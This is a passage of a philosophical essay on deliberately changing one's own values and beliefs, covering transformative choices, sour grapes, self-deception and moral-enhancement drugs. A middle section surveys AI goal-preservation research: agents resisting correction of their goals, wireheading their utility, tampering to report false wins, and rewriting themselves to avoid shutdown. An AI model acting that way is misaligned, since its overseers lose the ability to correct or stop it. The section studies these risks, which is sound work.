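Averaging the 4 and the 9 makes sense only if both numbers are on the same scale. Utility, like temperature, can be represented on different scales, and averaging a Celsius reading with a Fahrenheit one is a mistake. If the later parent's 9 were really 18 on the present self's scale, parenthood would win whenever the present self's weight was below about 0.86, rather than 0.6.

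One proposal is to score every self's outcomes on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Pettigrew objects that a man with a dark imagination could then make lemon ice cream more valuable to himself just by thinking of worse and worse tortures. Each new torture would become his worst outcome and score 0, so everything between it and his best outcome would score higher than before.

He prefers to rely on people's ability to compare differences. A mother might judge that the value she places on parenthood has risen by as much as the difference she used to see between two other outcomes. If that difference was 5 points on her old scale, where parenthood scored 4, parenthood now scores 9. Two such judgements about different outcomes are enough to fix the later scale. It seems reasonable to ask this of someone looking back, but the woman deciding whether to have a child has to make the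 comparison in advance, and she may have no idea how she would feel.

### Choosing what one cannot imagine

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul describes experiences that teach a person something she could learn in no other way, and experiences that change what she values. Becoming a parent may do both. Someone who has never had a child can read novels about parenthood and look after her nephews, but on Paul's view she still can't know what being a parent would be like for her. She therefore can't know how much she would value it, or make the calculation that rational choice seems to require. As Bykvist and Stefánsson note in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), Paul concludes only that such choices can't be rational if we assume what she regards as our culture's usual model of rational decision-making.

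Pettigrew and several other philosophers reply that she can treat her own future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. She needs to know how much she might value parenthood, not what it feels like. In an example with invented figures, 10% of parents value the experience at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If she has no reason to think she is unusual, she can use these as her probabilities, and the expected value of becoming a parent is

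0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If staying childless is worth 0 to her, she should stay childless.

Paul thinks that a person who chose this way would be alienated from her own decision, facing "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Pettigrew answers that she is using other parents' experience as evidence of what she would want herself, not copying what they want or letting the majority settle a moral question for her. This seems right, but it doesn't address Paul's other worry, from her discussion of mental corruption, that a person might not recognize her satisfied later self as herself.

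Sarah Moss objects to the evidence for a different reason. The woman may be an adoptive parent, or have a lot of help from her family, and the figures for such people may be very different. Moss concludes that the woman's probabilities don't amount to knowledge and so can't give her a reason to act. But as Pettigrew points out, a doctor whose treatment cured 98% of patients in a trial also can't rule out that her own patient belongs to a group it cures less often. If Moss is right, the difficulty affects many important decisions, not only transformative ones.

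Paul herself suggests choosing according to whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. For example, someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others hate, can decide whether to try it by asking how much she values finding out what it tastes like. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else she cares about. That may not matter much when the choice is about fruit, but curiosity alone would be a poor reason to have a child.

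### Wanting to want something

Some people already wish that their values were different. Giang cares only about serious things and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to care about seriousness slightly less. He expects that spending more time with his friend Gail will have this effect. One could say that he should follow his wish about his values rather than the values themselves. Pettigrew agrees that Giang should see more of Gail, but doubts that such wishes should always decide. A person could just as well respond to the conflict by dropping the wish. And if someone becomes a parent, her opinion about which values to have may change along with her values, so she would still have to choose between her present and future opinions.

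Agnes Callard describes a more gradual way to acquire a value, which she calls aspiration. In *Premise one*, Nora_Ammann (2023) writes that aspirants act on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a value they can't yet fully appreciate. Someone might eat at good restaurants because she suspects there is more to fine food than she can taste. She has an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good", and each meal may improve it. Callard regards this as a rational way to develop new values.

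Aspiration makes Paul's problem less severe when a person can proceed in stages. The woman who isn't sure about children could look after a friend's baby for a week and see whether she began to care about what parents care about. She would then be judging partly by her old values and partly by those she was beginning to acquire. But she can't become a parent by degrees, and a growing attachment doesn't prove that she has discovered something valuable. A cult recruit may also start with a vague sense that the members understand something he doesn't, and find it getting stronger with every meeting. Callard describes how someone can reasonably work towards a value they only partly grasp, but they still need some way to tell whether it is worth having.

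A sceptic could also say that the diner's deepest values never change. Perhaps she always wanted pleasure and has just found a new source of it, as Erik will by ninety. Nora_Ammann discusses this objection using the example of a man who learns to love poetry. The objection fits the diner fairly well, but it is less convincing for someone who comes to care about courage or her child's future even when these bring her no pleasure.

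Some values are also hard to acquire on purpose. Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, points out that a person can become braver by practising, for instance by walking in the woods at night. But someone who performs kind acts because she admires the beauty of a selfless character is thinking about herself. He suggests that she commit to a routine, such as joining a charity that will need her every day, so that she can stop thinking about her character and attend to the people she is helping.

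### Sour grapes

People also change their wants because they can't have what they want. Philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences. The usual example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and then decides that he didn't want them. Bovens compares several versions of the fable. In one, the fox loses his taste for grapes. In another, he still likes sweet grapes but comes to believe that these are sour. In a third, he decides that grapes are food for the lower classes, which changes how he looks at them without changing their flavour.

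Believing that the grapes are sour is the most suspect of these, because the fox has deceived himself. He was sure they were ripe until he failed to reach them. The others needn't involve any error. If a smoker finds the shop closed and reminds herself that cigarettes are bad for her, her belief is true and she held it all along. A person who moves from the city to the country and learns to enjoy hiking more than the theatre hasn't made a mistake either.

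But an adjustment can be free of error and still be bad for the person who makes it. Bovens warns that people who are too good at coping may lose the courage to change their situation. An underpaid worker might develop simple tastes when he should ask for a raise. When nothing can be done, Bovens thinks adjusting one's wants is often the best way to cope. So the woman in the oppressive society, who could still campaign, differs from someone who has lost a leg and learns to love chess instead of running.

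It isn't always obvious which situation a person is in, and once she has adapted she has less reason to find out. One check is to ask what she would do if the obstacle disappeared. Bovens describes a friend who always flew from New York to Boston and pitied people who took the train. When her company made her take the train, she said she liked it. If the company let her fly again and she stayed on the train, that would suggest she had come to prefer it. If she went straight back to flying, she had probably been making the best of things.

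The patient could use the same distinction. If nothing could improve her chances, she might do well to care less about the next decade and more about the next few months. But the pill can improve them, so she would repeat the underpaid worker's mistake if she learned not to mind dying.

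## Would a rational agent rewrite its own goals?

People usually change their final values slowly and can't be sure of the result. A program that could edit its own code might replace its goals in a single step, so AI researchers have asked whether it ever would do so. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will try to keep the goals it has, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the argument in 2014. Both thought it applied to almost any goal.

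Suppose a machine wants there to be as many paperclips as possible and can make 100 a day for the next ten days. It could rewrite itself so that from tomorrow it wants staples instead. Keeping its goal would produce 1,000 paperclips, while rewriting itself would produce 100 paperclips and 900 staples. After the rewrite it would prefer the staples, but it is deciding today, when it cares only about paperclips, so it should keep its goal. Its reason is that a later self that shares the goal will do more to achieve it. It doesn't also have to value the goal for its own sake or dislike change.

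The machine decides by its present values, which is only one of the ways Pettigrew considers for a person to decide.

### Gandhi's pills

Eliezer Yudkowsky's example is the pacifist Mohandas Gandhi. In the *preference stability* version, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then commit murders, and he doesn't want people murdered. In erratio's version, the pill makes murder seem acceptable to Gandhi but leaves his other values unchanged. He still has no reason to take it, even though he would feel no remorse afterwards.

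In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander makes the offer harder to refuse. Each pill now makes Gandhi only 1% less reluctant to kill and earns him a million dollars. At 99% of his original reluctance, he would behave almost exactly as before, and he could do a lot of good with the money. Suppose Gandhi is willing to drop to 95% but no lower, so he takes five pills. Once he is at 95%, he is just as willing to drop another five points, so he takes five more, and the same thing happens at 90%. After twenty rounds, he has $100 million and no longer objects to murder.

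Each Gandhi makes a bargain that looks good by his own standards if he assumes he will stop there. If the original Gandhi asks what he will do once he reaches 95%, he can see that the first five pills will lead to all the others, so he should refuse them. Alexander suggests that he could instead set a "fence" at some arbitrary level, such as 95%, and commit to not going past it. The Gandhi at 95% will want to move the fence, so something has to stop him, such as a friend who locks up the remaining pills.

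### Three ways to score the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model to find out when it fails. They start with an ordinary agent that acts step by step. At each step it takes an action, and the environment responds with something it can observe. The agent's policy, here a rule for acting and not for believing, chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. A utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1. The agent counts later scores for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so its total is

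s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …

where s₁ is its score at the first step. If γ is 0.9, a perfect score at every step gives a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Everitt and colleagues then let each action both affect the world and set the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. An agent that doesn't want to change selects the one it already has. Otherwise, the new policy chooses the next action, and with it the policy after that. The agent can make any change at any time, and its utility function neither rewards nor punishes change in itself.

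Their example is a program that plays chess by typing its moves and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command resetting its utility function to 1, whatever happens on the board. Whether it will use the command depends on how it works out the value of doing so. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
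- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions even if it installs a different one.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but it knows that whatever it installs will choose its later actions.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program averages 0.6 a step while it tries to win. If it used the command, it would choose its current move well but then stop trying, and it would average 0.1 from the next step on.

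| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of using the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Uses the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. For a hedonistic agent, no policy is better than one that always sets its utility function to 1, because that gives the highest possible total. The agent can then do anything and still get a perfect score. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, and people might struggle to stop it. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to changing itself and staying the same, so it may wreck its own policy by accident.

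The theorem about realistic agents is more reassuring. If such an agent's first policy is the best one by its original utility function, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by that function. The agent gives every possible observation some chance of happening, so a new policy that would do worse after any of them would have a lower expected total utility than the old one, and an agent choosing optimally wouldn't install it. The new policy must therefore choose well too, including when it chooses its own successor, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster or to include bad instructions for situations it will never reach.

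Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent won't modify itself if it does so only for a strict improvement. But Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, because they see no improvement in changing. Without Hibbard's condition, an ignorant agent might damage itself because it is indifferent between changing and staying the same. A realistic agent is indifferent only between changes that do no harm.

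Hibbard argues that his result does not stop an agent from improving its beliefs, because the agent improves its predictions by looking back at what it has observed, and its existing rule already tells it to do this. The result would be an obstacle if the agent had to compare ways of predicting the world by their future results, since it would have to forecast those results using its present way of predicting. Similarly, a person who conditionalizes can change nearly all her credences without changing her belief-forming policy.

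A realistic agent protects whatever goal it starts with, even a bad one. If its designers made a mistake in the utility function, it will resist correction. If they meant it to learn its goals gradually, it will try to stop learning and keep the ones it has. The chess program might also keep its utility function but tamper with the game so that it reports false wins. Everitt and colleagues measure success by the original utility function because they assume it captures what the designers want. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't assume that her present values have similar authority over her later ones.

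### Agents that make mistakes

The theorem also requires a realistic agent to choose perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied four kinds of imperfect agent. One sometimes picks an action slightly worse than the best. The other three always pick what looks best to them, but one has a slightly wrong utility function, one has slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, and one has the wrong discount factor.

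Suppose an agent chooses imperfectly, and a single choice may reduce its expected total by at most ε. By step t, it could be on course to fall short of what it could still have achieved by as much as ε/γ^(t−1), capped at the whole amount. If an agent's utility function is instead wrong by at most ε at each step, its loss never exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. The next table gives the worst cases when γ is 0.9, ε is 0.01 for each agent and the most either can achieve is 10.

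| Step | Imperfect choices | Slightly wrong utility function | Slightly wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 51 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.65 |

Only the first column grows, and it does so because of discounting. The sizes of the columns aren't comparable, since an error of 0.01 means something different for each agent. A loss of 1.94 that begins fifty steps from now counts for only 1.94 × 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.01 today, so an agent that makes mistakes of that size may install a policy that will do serious damage later. If it couldn't modify itself, it might still make a small mistake today, but it would keep choosing by its original goal at every later step. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs also makes bad choices, but it sees no reason to install anything that would make them worse.

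These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. With γ at 0.99, the loss at step 51 would be only about 0.017 out of a possible 100. The researchers also assume that the agent can install anything and that nobody can correct it. Still, no real system chooses perfectly in a complicated environment, so the theorem about realistic agents can't guarantee that a real system will keep its goals.

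### Does dropping a goal break any rule?

Omohundro and Bostrom think that goal preservation follows from instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They call instrumental rationality "means-rationality" and distinguish it from "ends-rationality", which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, so he can't argue that it will have good reasons to prefer one goal to another. He has to rely on means-rationality, and Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can drop a goal without being means-irrational.

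In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, and in the morning she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it half finished. She worked towards the goal for as long as she had it. They conclude that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time.

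An obvious reply is that pressing the button was itself a required means. It would have been irrational for Marian to throw away the rest of her paint on the first evening while she still wanted a blue wall, even though she wouldn't have needed the paint until the next day. Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will lack the means later, but they make an exception when what one will lack is the goal. If Marian had no paint, she would fail to achieve something she still wanted, but if she no longer had the goal, she wouldn't be failing at anything she was trying to do.

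Critics answer that means-rationality requires people to take the means to their ends, not to achieve them. On this view Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. This seems right for a goal like hers. She wants a blue wall, not just success at whatever she is trying to do, so losing the goal is as bad for her purpose as losing the paint. Similarly, Gandhi doesn't want people killed, and it wouldn't comfort him to know that if he became a killer he would live up to his new standards.

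A rational agent whose goal concerns only the present has no reason to protect that goal from later change. Suppose a machine cares only about how many paperclips it makes today. It can choose between two actions that each make ten, but one of them will also cause it to want cakes tomorrow. It has no reason to avoid that one. So to show that an agent will protect its goal, we have to show that the goal is about the future as well as that the agent is rational.

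Southan and colleagues accept that an agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it, and they don't predict that artificial agents will abandon their goals. They deny only that abandoning a goal would be instrumentally irrational. Gandhi might have another reason to refuse the pill, such as a belief that murder is wrong, but Bostrom's argument is meant to cover agents that have no moral beliefs. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin challenges Bostrom's argument differently, by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal and whether existing answers can support the argument.

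### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's claim without assuming anything about what the agent wants. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and treats the strength of her desire for each possible outcome as a number drawn at random. She isn't expected to prefer any outcome to any other, and we can't infer how much she desires one outcome from how much she desires another. If she has to choose among n options, Gallow counts her as biased towards one of them when her chance of choosing it is greater than 1/n.

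He finds that Sia is biased towards preserving her desires, as Bostrom thought. She is also biased towards options that leave less to chance and options that give her more choices later. A simple calculation shows how the first bias could arise. Suppose Sia can keep her desires or exchange them for unrelated ones, and will then choose between two outcomes, with a different pair for each option. If she keeps her desires, she will get whichever outcome of the first pair she now prefers. If she exchanges them, she is equally likely to get either outcome of the second pair. When the values she now places on the four outcomes are drawn from the same bell curve, keeping her desires is the better option about 70% of the time. In the remaining cases, she now likes the second pair of outcomes enough that exchanging her desires is better.

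Such a bias is much weaker than a rule that every rational agent keeps its goals. Gallow doesn't find a similar bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and he thinks his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would be catastrophic by default. He also doubts that training a system for a particular task would give it random desires, although he grants the assumption for the sake of argument. Sia ranks her options by her present desires, even when an option would change those desires, so Gallow's result doesn't answer Southan and colleagues.

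### When changing a goal serves it

Sometimes an agent that judges everything by its present goals should still change them. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia has two buttons, and her only goal is to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes her want only to press the left one. She could keep her present goal by always pressing the right button, but then she would never press the left one. If she presses the left button, she will then alternate between the two, so half of her presses will be on the left.

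An agent can also benefit from changing its goal when others can tell what that goal is. Parfit's driver spent the night in the desert because the stranger could see that he wouldn't pay, and Gauthier thought that farmers with the right dispositions could avoid this kind of problem. An artificial agent might face the same problem if its programmers could read its code. Suppose they are about to switch off a paperclip maximizer because they fear it will turn them into paperclips. It could promise to respect their interests, but they can see that it would break the promise once it no longer needed them. If it rewrites itself to care about people as well as paperclips, they may let it run. It might then make a thousand paperclips instead of a million, but it would have made none if they had switched it off.

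The rewritten machine would have reason to protect its new goals. It might even search its own code in case its earlier self had hidden a way to restore the old goal, and the programmers would be wise to search too.

Two agents might also gain by exchanging goals. In a comment on the post by erratio, Mestroyer imagines that Alex has a talent for painting but cares only about how much good music there is, while Beth has a talent for composing but cares only about good paintings. If they exchange goals, Alex will want to paint and Beth will want to compose, so there will be more music, as Alex originally wanted, and more paintings, as Beth did. They could instead promise to work for each other, but then Alex might stop painting once Beth had written the music, whereas after an exchange neither would want to stop.

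Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such trades, because they assume that the environment responds the same way however an agent modifies itself. Hibbard similarly assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program. Both assumptions fail when programmers inspect a machine's code before deciding whether to switch it off. The theorem also doesn't cover Alexander's offer to Gandhi, because Gandhi gets the money only if he changes. If a friend could reliably stop him at 95%, the $5 million might save enough lives to make the first five pills a good choice by his original values.

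## When does changing oneself wrong oneself or other people?

An agent can have good reason to change her own mind and still wrong someone by doing it. The expected utility calculation in favour of the patient taking the pill included only what she cares about. Suppose she has a young son and gives little thought to what will happen to him if she dies. Taking the pill may still have the higher expected utility even if it stops her from naming a guardian, but her son would have a complaint that the calculation leaves out.

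### Florence Foster Jenkins

Moral philosophers have written mostly about self-deception, which can be unintentional, but their criticisms apply at least as strongly to people who mislead themselves on purpose. In the eighteenth century, Bishop Joseph Butler thought self-deception corrupted a person's whole moral character, and Adam Smith blamed it for half the disorders of human life. Szabados, in *The Morality of Self-Deception*, replies that no sensitive and reasonable person could accept Butler's argument that it is always immoral.

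MacKenzie, in *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure*, thinks these older charges fit the high-ranking Nazis who insisted they had no idea what was happening in the concentration camps, but not Florence Foster Jenkins. Jenkins was a New York socialite who loved music, played the piano well and could judge other people's performances, but she sang terribly and didn't know it. She surrounded herself with flatterers, put her bad reviews down to jealousy, and eventually sang at Carnegie Hall, where the audience roared with laughter. She did nobody much harm, but few people would want to be like her.

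MacKenzie starts from the claim that people deceive themselves about things they value. She has believed for more than five years that she will soon watch the art film *Last Year at Marienbad*, but she has no such illusions about a television baking contest, because she takes no pride in watching it. Valuing something also commits a person to treating it accordingly. It would make no sense to claim to love the environment while supporting illegal logging. Self-deception interferes with acting on that commitment. Jenkins wanted to honour opera but turned serious arias into comedy. Even if nobody had heard her, she would not have known how well she sang and would have missed the disappointment that is part of caring about singing well.

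So far this shows only that Jenkins failed by her own standards. MacKenzie argues that this was also a moral failure by comparing it with how we treat other people. We should take a friend's tap dancing seriously simply because she has built part of her life around it, and MacKenzie thinks we owe our own projects the same respect.

This last step assumes that people have duties to themselves. Some philosophers doubt this, because a person can usually release others from what they owe her, and so could presumably release herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* divides the traditional examples into self-care and self-respect, and notes that the two can conflict. They seem to conflict for the patient, since self-care favours the pill and self-respect may favour facing the truth. MacKenzie accepts that a dying patient may be justified in deceiving herself,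 but thinks the patient then loses her last chance to engage with her life as it really is. The pill has more in its favour than ordinary denial, because it gives the patient a better chance of keeping the life she values.

A drug that ended Jenkins's interest in singing would remove the conflict without deceiving her. MacKenzie could still object, because she thinks we also owe it to ourselves to examine which values are worth keeping, and the drug would let Jenkins skip that.

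### Convictions that are part of who we are

Ranalli argues in *An Ethics of Philosophical Belief* that some beliefs need more protection than others. A traveller who hears that her train now leaves from another platform simply changes her mind. But if she stopped believing that her children's lives had value, she would change her relationships and her sense of who she is.

In Ranalli's main example, Sarah believes that her partner Clara loves her. She reads a philosophy paper arguing that love doesn't exist, can't find a mistake in it, and stops believing. A few days later she reads a reply and believes again. Sarah ends up where she began, but Ranalli thinks Clara could rightly feel wronged, because Sarah let two journal articles decide whether she believed Clara loved her. Lowering her confidence slightly might be harmless, but a father who told his children he thought it only slightly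 more likely than not that their lives had value would hurt them.

Ranalli concludes that a person may set aside theoretical arguments that threaten a belief of this kind, even if doing so is epistemically irrational. Courts similarly exclude some evidence because of how the police obtained it, not because it is weak. The permission doesn't extend to ordinary evidence, so if Clara says she no longer loves Sarah, Sarah must take that into account.

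A racist whose marriage and friendships depend on his racism could claim the same permission. Ranalli answers that racist beliefs are bad enough to outweigh whatever he would lose by giving them up. And since the permission covers only theory, it would at most let him ignore egalitarian philosophy, not what the people he despises tell him about their lives. The first answer gives others grounds to criticize him, but it can't guide him, because he thinks his beliefs are good. The second is more useful because he could follow it without agreeing that he is wrong. But it does little about beliefs that ordinary experience hardly bears on, so someone whose creed concerned only the afterlife could set aside nearly every argument against it.

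### People who rely on one's judgment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* credits Linehan with the principle that the more harm a belief could lead to, the more carefully a person should examine it. This explains why overconfidence was merely embarrassing in Jenkins but a serious wrong in Clifford's shipowner, whose passengers trusted him with their lives. MacKenzie borrows a case from Carla Bagnoli in which a mother deceives herself about her daughter's anorexia because she cares about her daughter's health, even though her daughter needs her to notice the illness.

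The same duty limits deliberate changes. A surgeon might take a drug to stop worrying about mistakes and feel much better. But if she also stopped checking her work, her patients would suffer, and they had agreed to rely on her judgment as it was before she took the drug.

Friends may want to be judged more favorably than the evidence supports. In an example from *Reframing Epistemic Partiality* (Soter 2025), Mateo has good evidence that his best friend Shelby cheated in an exam. A reliable teaching assistant saw her staring at her arm, which now has a smudge of ink on it. Shelby has cheated before and lied about it, and this time she did much better than usual. Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller think a good friend may have to discount such evidence. Many people seem to agree. In studies by Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo, participants said that a close friend should think better of a wrongdoer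 than the evidence allows.

The opposite view is that Mateo owes Shelby support only in what he says and does. He might then defend her in public while privately thinking her guilty, which Keller regards as faking. Soter suggests that Mateo should keep his estimate of the evidence but not let it guide him, much as a person can hold back justified anger. He would avoid dwelling on the last time Shelby cheated, and would trust her with an important part of their next group project. This takes continued effort, but he can do it without deceiving himself about the evidence.

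Soter's proposal also protects other people better than a pill that convinced Mateo of Shelby's innocence. If Shelby applied for a job guarding exam papers, he could still consult the estimate he had kept. Shelby might not want him to take the pill either, since she presumably hopes he will trust her because of what he knows about her. *Epistemic Partialism and Taking Our Friends Seriously* (2024) proposes a more modest demand, that we take our friends seriously. Mateo might do this by asking Shelby what happened and giving real weight to her answer.

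### Making oneself unable to see a duty

Suppose a factory manager ought to warn the neighbours about a chemical leak. To avoid this duty, she takes a pill that makes her certain the chemical is harmless, and the next day she sincerely tells them that their water is safe. She isn't lying, and as far as she can now see, she has nothing to report. But the water is as dangerous as before, and she deliberately made herself unaware of the danger.

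Helms argues that people are responsible for their beliefs only through earlier choices that shaped them, and only as far as they could foresee and control the results. Without those limits, someone could be to blame for a bad belief because she happened to walk down the wrong aisle of a library. Helms admits that it will often be hard to tell how much blame someone deserves. Ordinary self-deception is one such case. Neil Levy argues that self-deceivers are seldom aware of their bias and so can't restrain it, while Dana Nelkin asks whether they had the capacity to recognize and resist it. The manager's case is much easier to judge because she picked the belief and knew what it would lead her to say. She is responsible for misleading the neighbours even though, by the time she did it, she could no longer see that it was wrong.

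If the pill also made her cruel to her children, and nobody could have predicted this, she would be responsible at most for taking a risk. A weaker pill might leave her fairly confident but still able to respond to evidence. If she then ignored the neighbours when they fell ill, she would commit a second wrong.

It isn't always wrong to make oneself unable to recognise a duty. Parfit's householder takes a drug that stops him from seeing, for a quarter of an hour, that he ought to protect his children, but he takes it to protect them. If he hurt one of them, he would be responsible for accepting that risk, though perhaps not to blame, because every alternative was more dangerous. The manager can't defend herself this way, because her pill did nothing for the neighbours.

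### Kindness and love from a pill

A change of values seems easier to defend if other people will benefit from it. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) considers drugs that a person could reasonably expect to improve her motives overall, for example by weakening a racial aversion or an impulse to violence. He argues that taking one would probably be permissible if she would otherwise have some bad motives, chose freely and for the best reasons, and risked no side effects. He thinks that if she has reason to get rid of a prejudice by reflecting on it, she also has reason to do so with a drug.

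Even so, many people are reluctant. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* cites a survey in which respondents, asked about nineteen traits, were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. John Harris objects that such drugs would take away the "freedom to fall", which *Moral enhancement and the good life* interprets as the ability to choose to do wrong. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* objects that even someone who consents becomes a passive recipient, because the drug bypasses her reasoning.

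*Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes two imaginary women who are bad-tempered and dishonest and want to improve. Alison spends years reading, reflecting and practising. Beth doesn't want to make the effort, so she takes a pill that gives her exactly the character and moral beliefs Alison ends up with.

Beth's kindness seems to be her own, because she wanted it beforehand and presumably approves of it afterwards. Since she now has Alison's beliefs, she can also give Alison's reasons for being honest, much as Cook's Nick could give good reasons for accepting evolution. She deserves less credit for the change, but Gordon and colleagues point out that credit may not matter most, given how many people Alison might mistreat while she is still improving. A pill that gave Beth warm feelings without understanding would be more worrying, because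 she might be as generous to a swindler as to his victims.

Drugs that affect love raise a similar question. Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu describe Stella and Mario, a couple who still care about each other but now relate only as parents. A drug might help them restore what they had. Herissone-Kelly, in *Controlling Love*, sees little difficulty if the drug relieves a depression that had come between two partners, because it only removes an obstacle. But if Stella took a hormone that directly strengthened attachment, neither of them could be sure that her renewed feeling was love for Mario, grounded in reasons, and not just an effect of the hormone. Beth's case is different because the people she meets mainly need her to treat them well, whereas Mario also wants Stella to love him for who he is.

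Earp and Savulescu also discuss Bonnie, who wants to leave a violent partner but still loves him. They propose a drug that would weaken her love, on three conditions. Her feelings must be clearly undesirable, she must give informed and voluntary consent in pursuit of a goal she endorses on reflection, and she must be unable to overcome the feelings otherwise without unacceptable sacrifices. Lopez-Cantero (2020), in *Love by (Someone Else's) Choice*, replies that love itself shapes what people want on reflection. Someone might sincerely choose a love drug mainly because her partner would like her to, and the usual tests for coercion might not detect this influence.

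### Safeguards

Some of the proposed safeguards answer the objection that a drug bypasses reasoning. Earp and Savulescu's third condition partly answers it by reserving drugs for people who can't reasonably manage without them. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* discusses giving drugs only a "facilitating" role in moral learning, so that the person still has to reflect and make an effort. Gordon and colleagues suggest that psychedelics could work this way.

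Another objection is that a person who agrees to psychedelic treatment for depression hasn't agreed to a new outlook on life. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* reports that users moved away from the view that everything is physical, and that most such shifts lasted up to six months. Fuller consent would help, and *Ritual to relief* recommends warning patients that their personality, values and beliefs may change. But Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, argues that patients can't know in advance what such effects will be like, so a warning only partly solves the problem.

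Being able to reverse a change eases the fear of losing oneself. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* reports a view that doctors typically have to stop a treatment if it drastically changes the patient's identity, while mild changes may be acceptable. But the changed person may not want to stop. A drug that wears off by itself, like the householder's, is therefore safer than one that lasts until she chooses to take an antidote.

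Telling the people affected would answer the complaints of the patient's son and the surgeon's patients, because they or their families could make other arrangements. It would also work when the agent has to forget what she did. If the patient's sister knew about the pill, she could make sure the boy had a guardian.

Outside review can help because people often can't see their own bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who authorize a community to referee their beliefs. This might help the racist too, but not if he chose other racists as referees. Jenkins was surrounded by flatterers, who only made her more confident. A reviewer has to be willing to disagree and should have nothing to gain from the change, which would rule out those flatterers and, in Lopez-Cantero's example, the partner who wants the drug to work.
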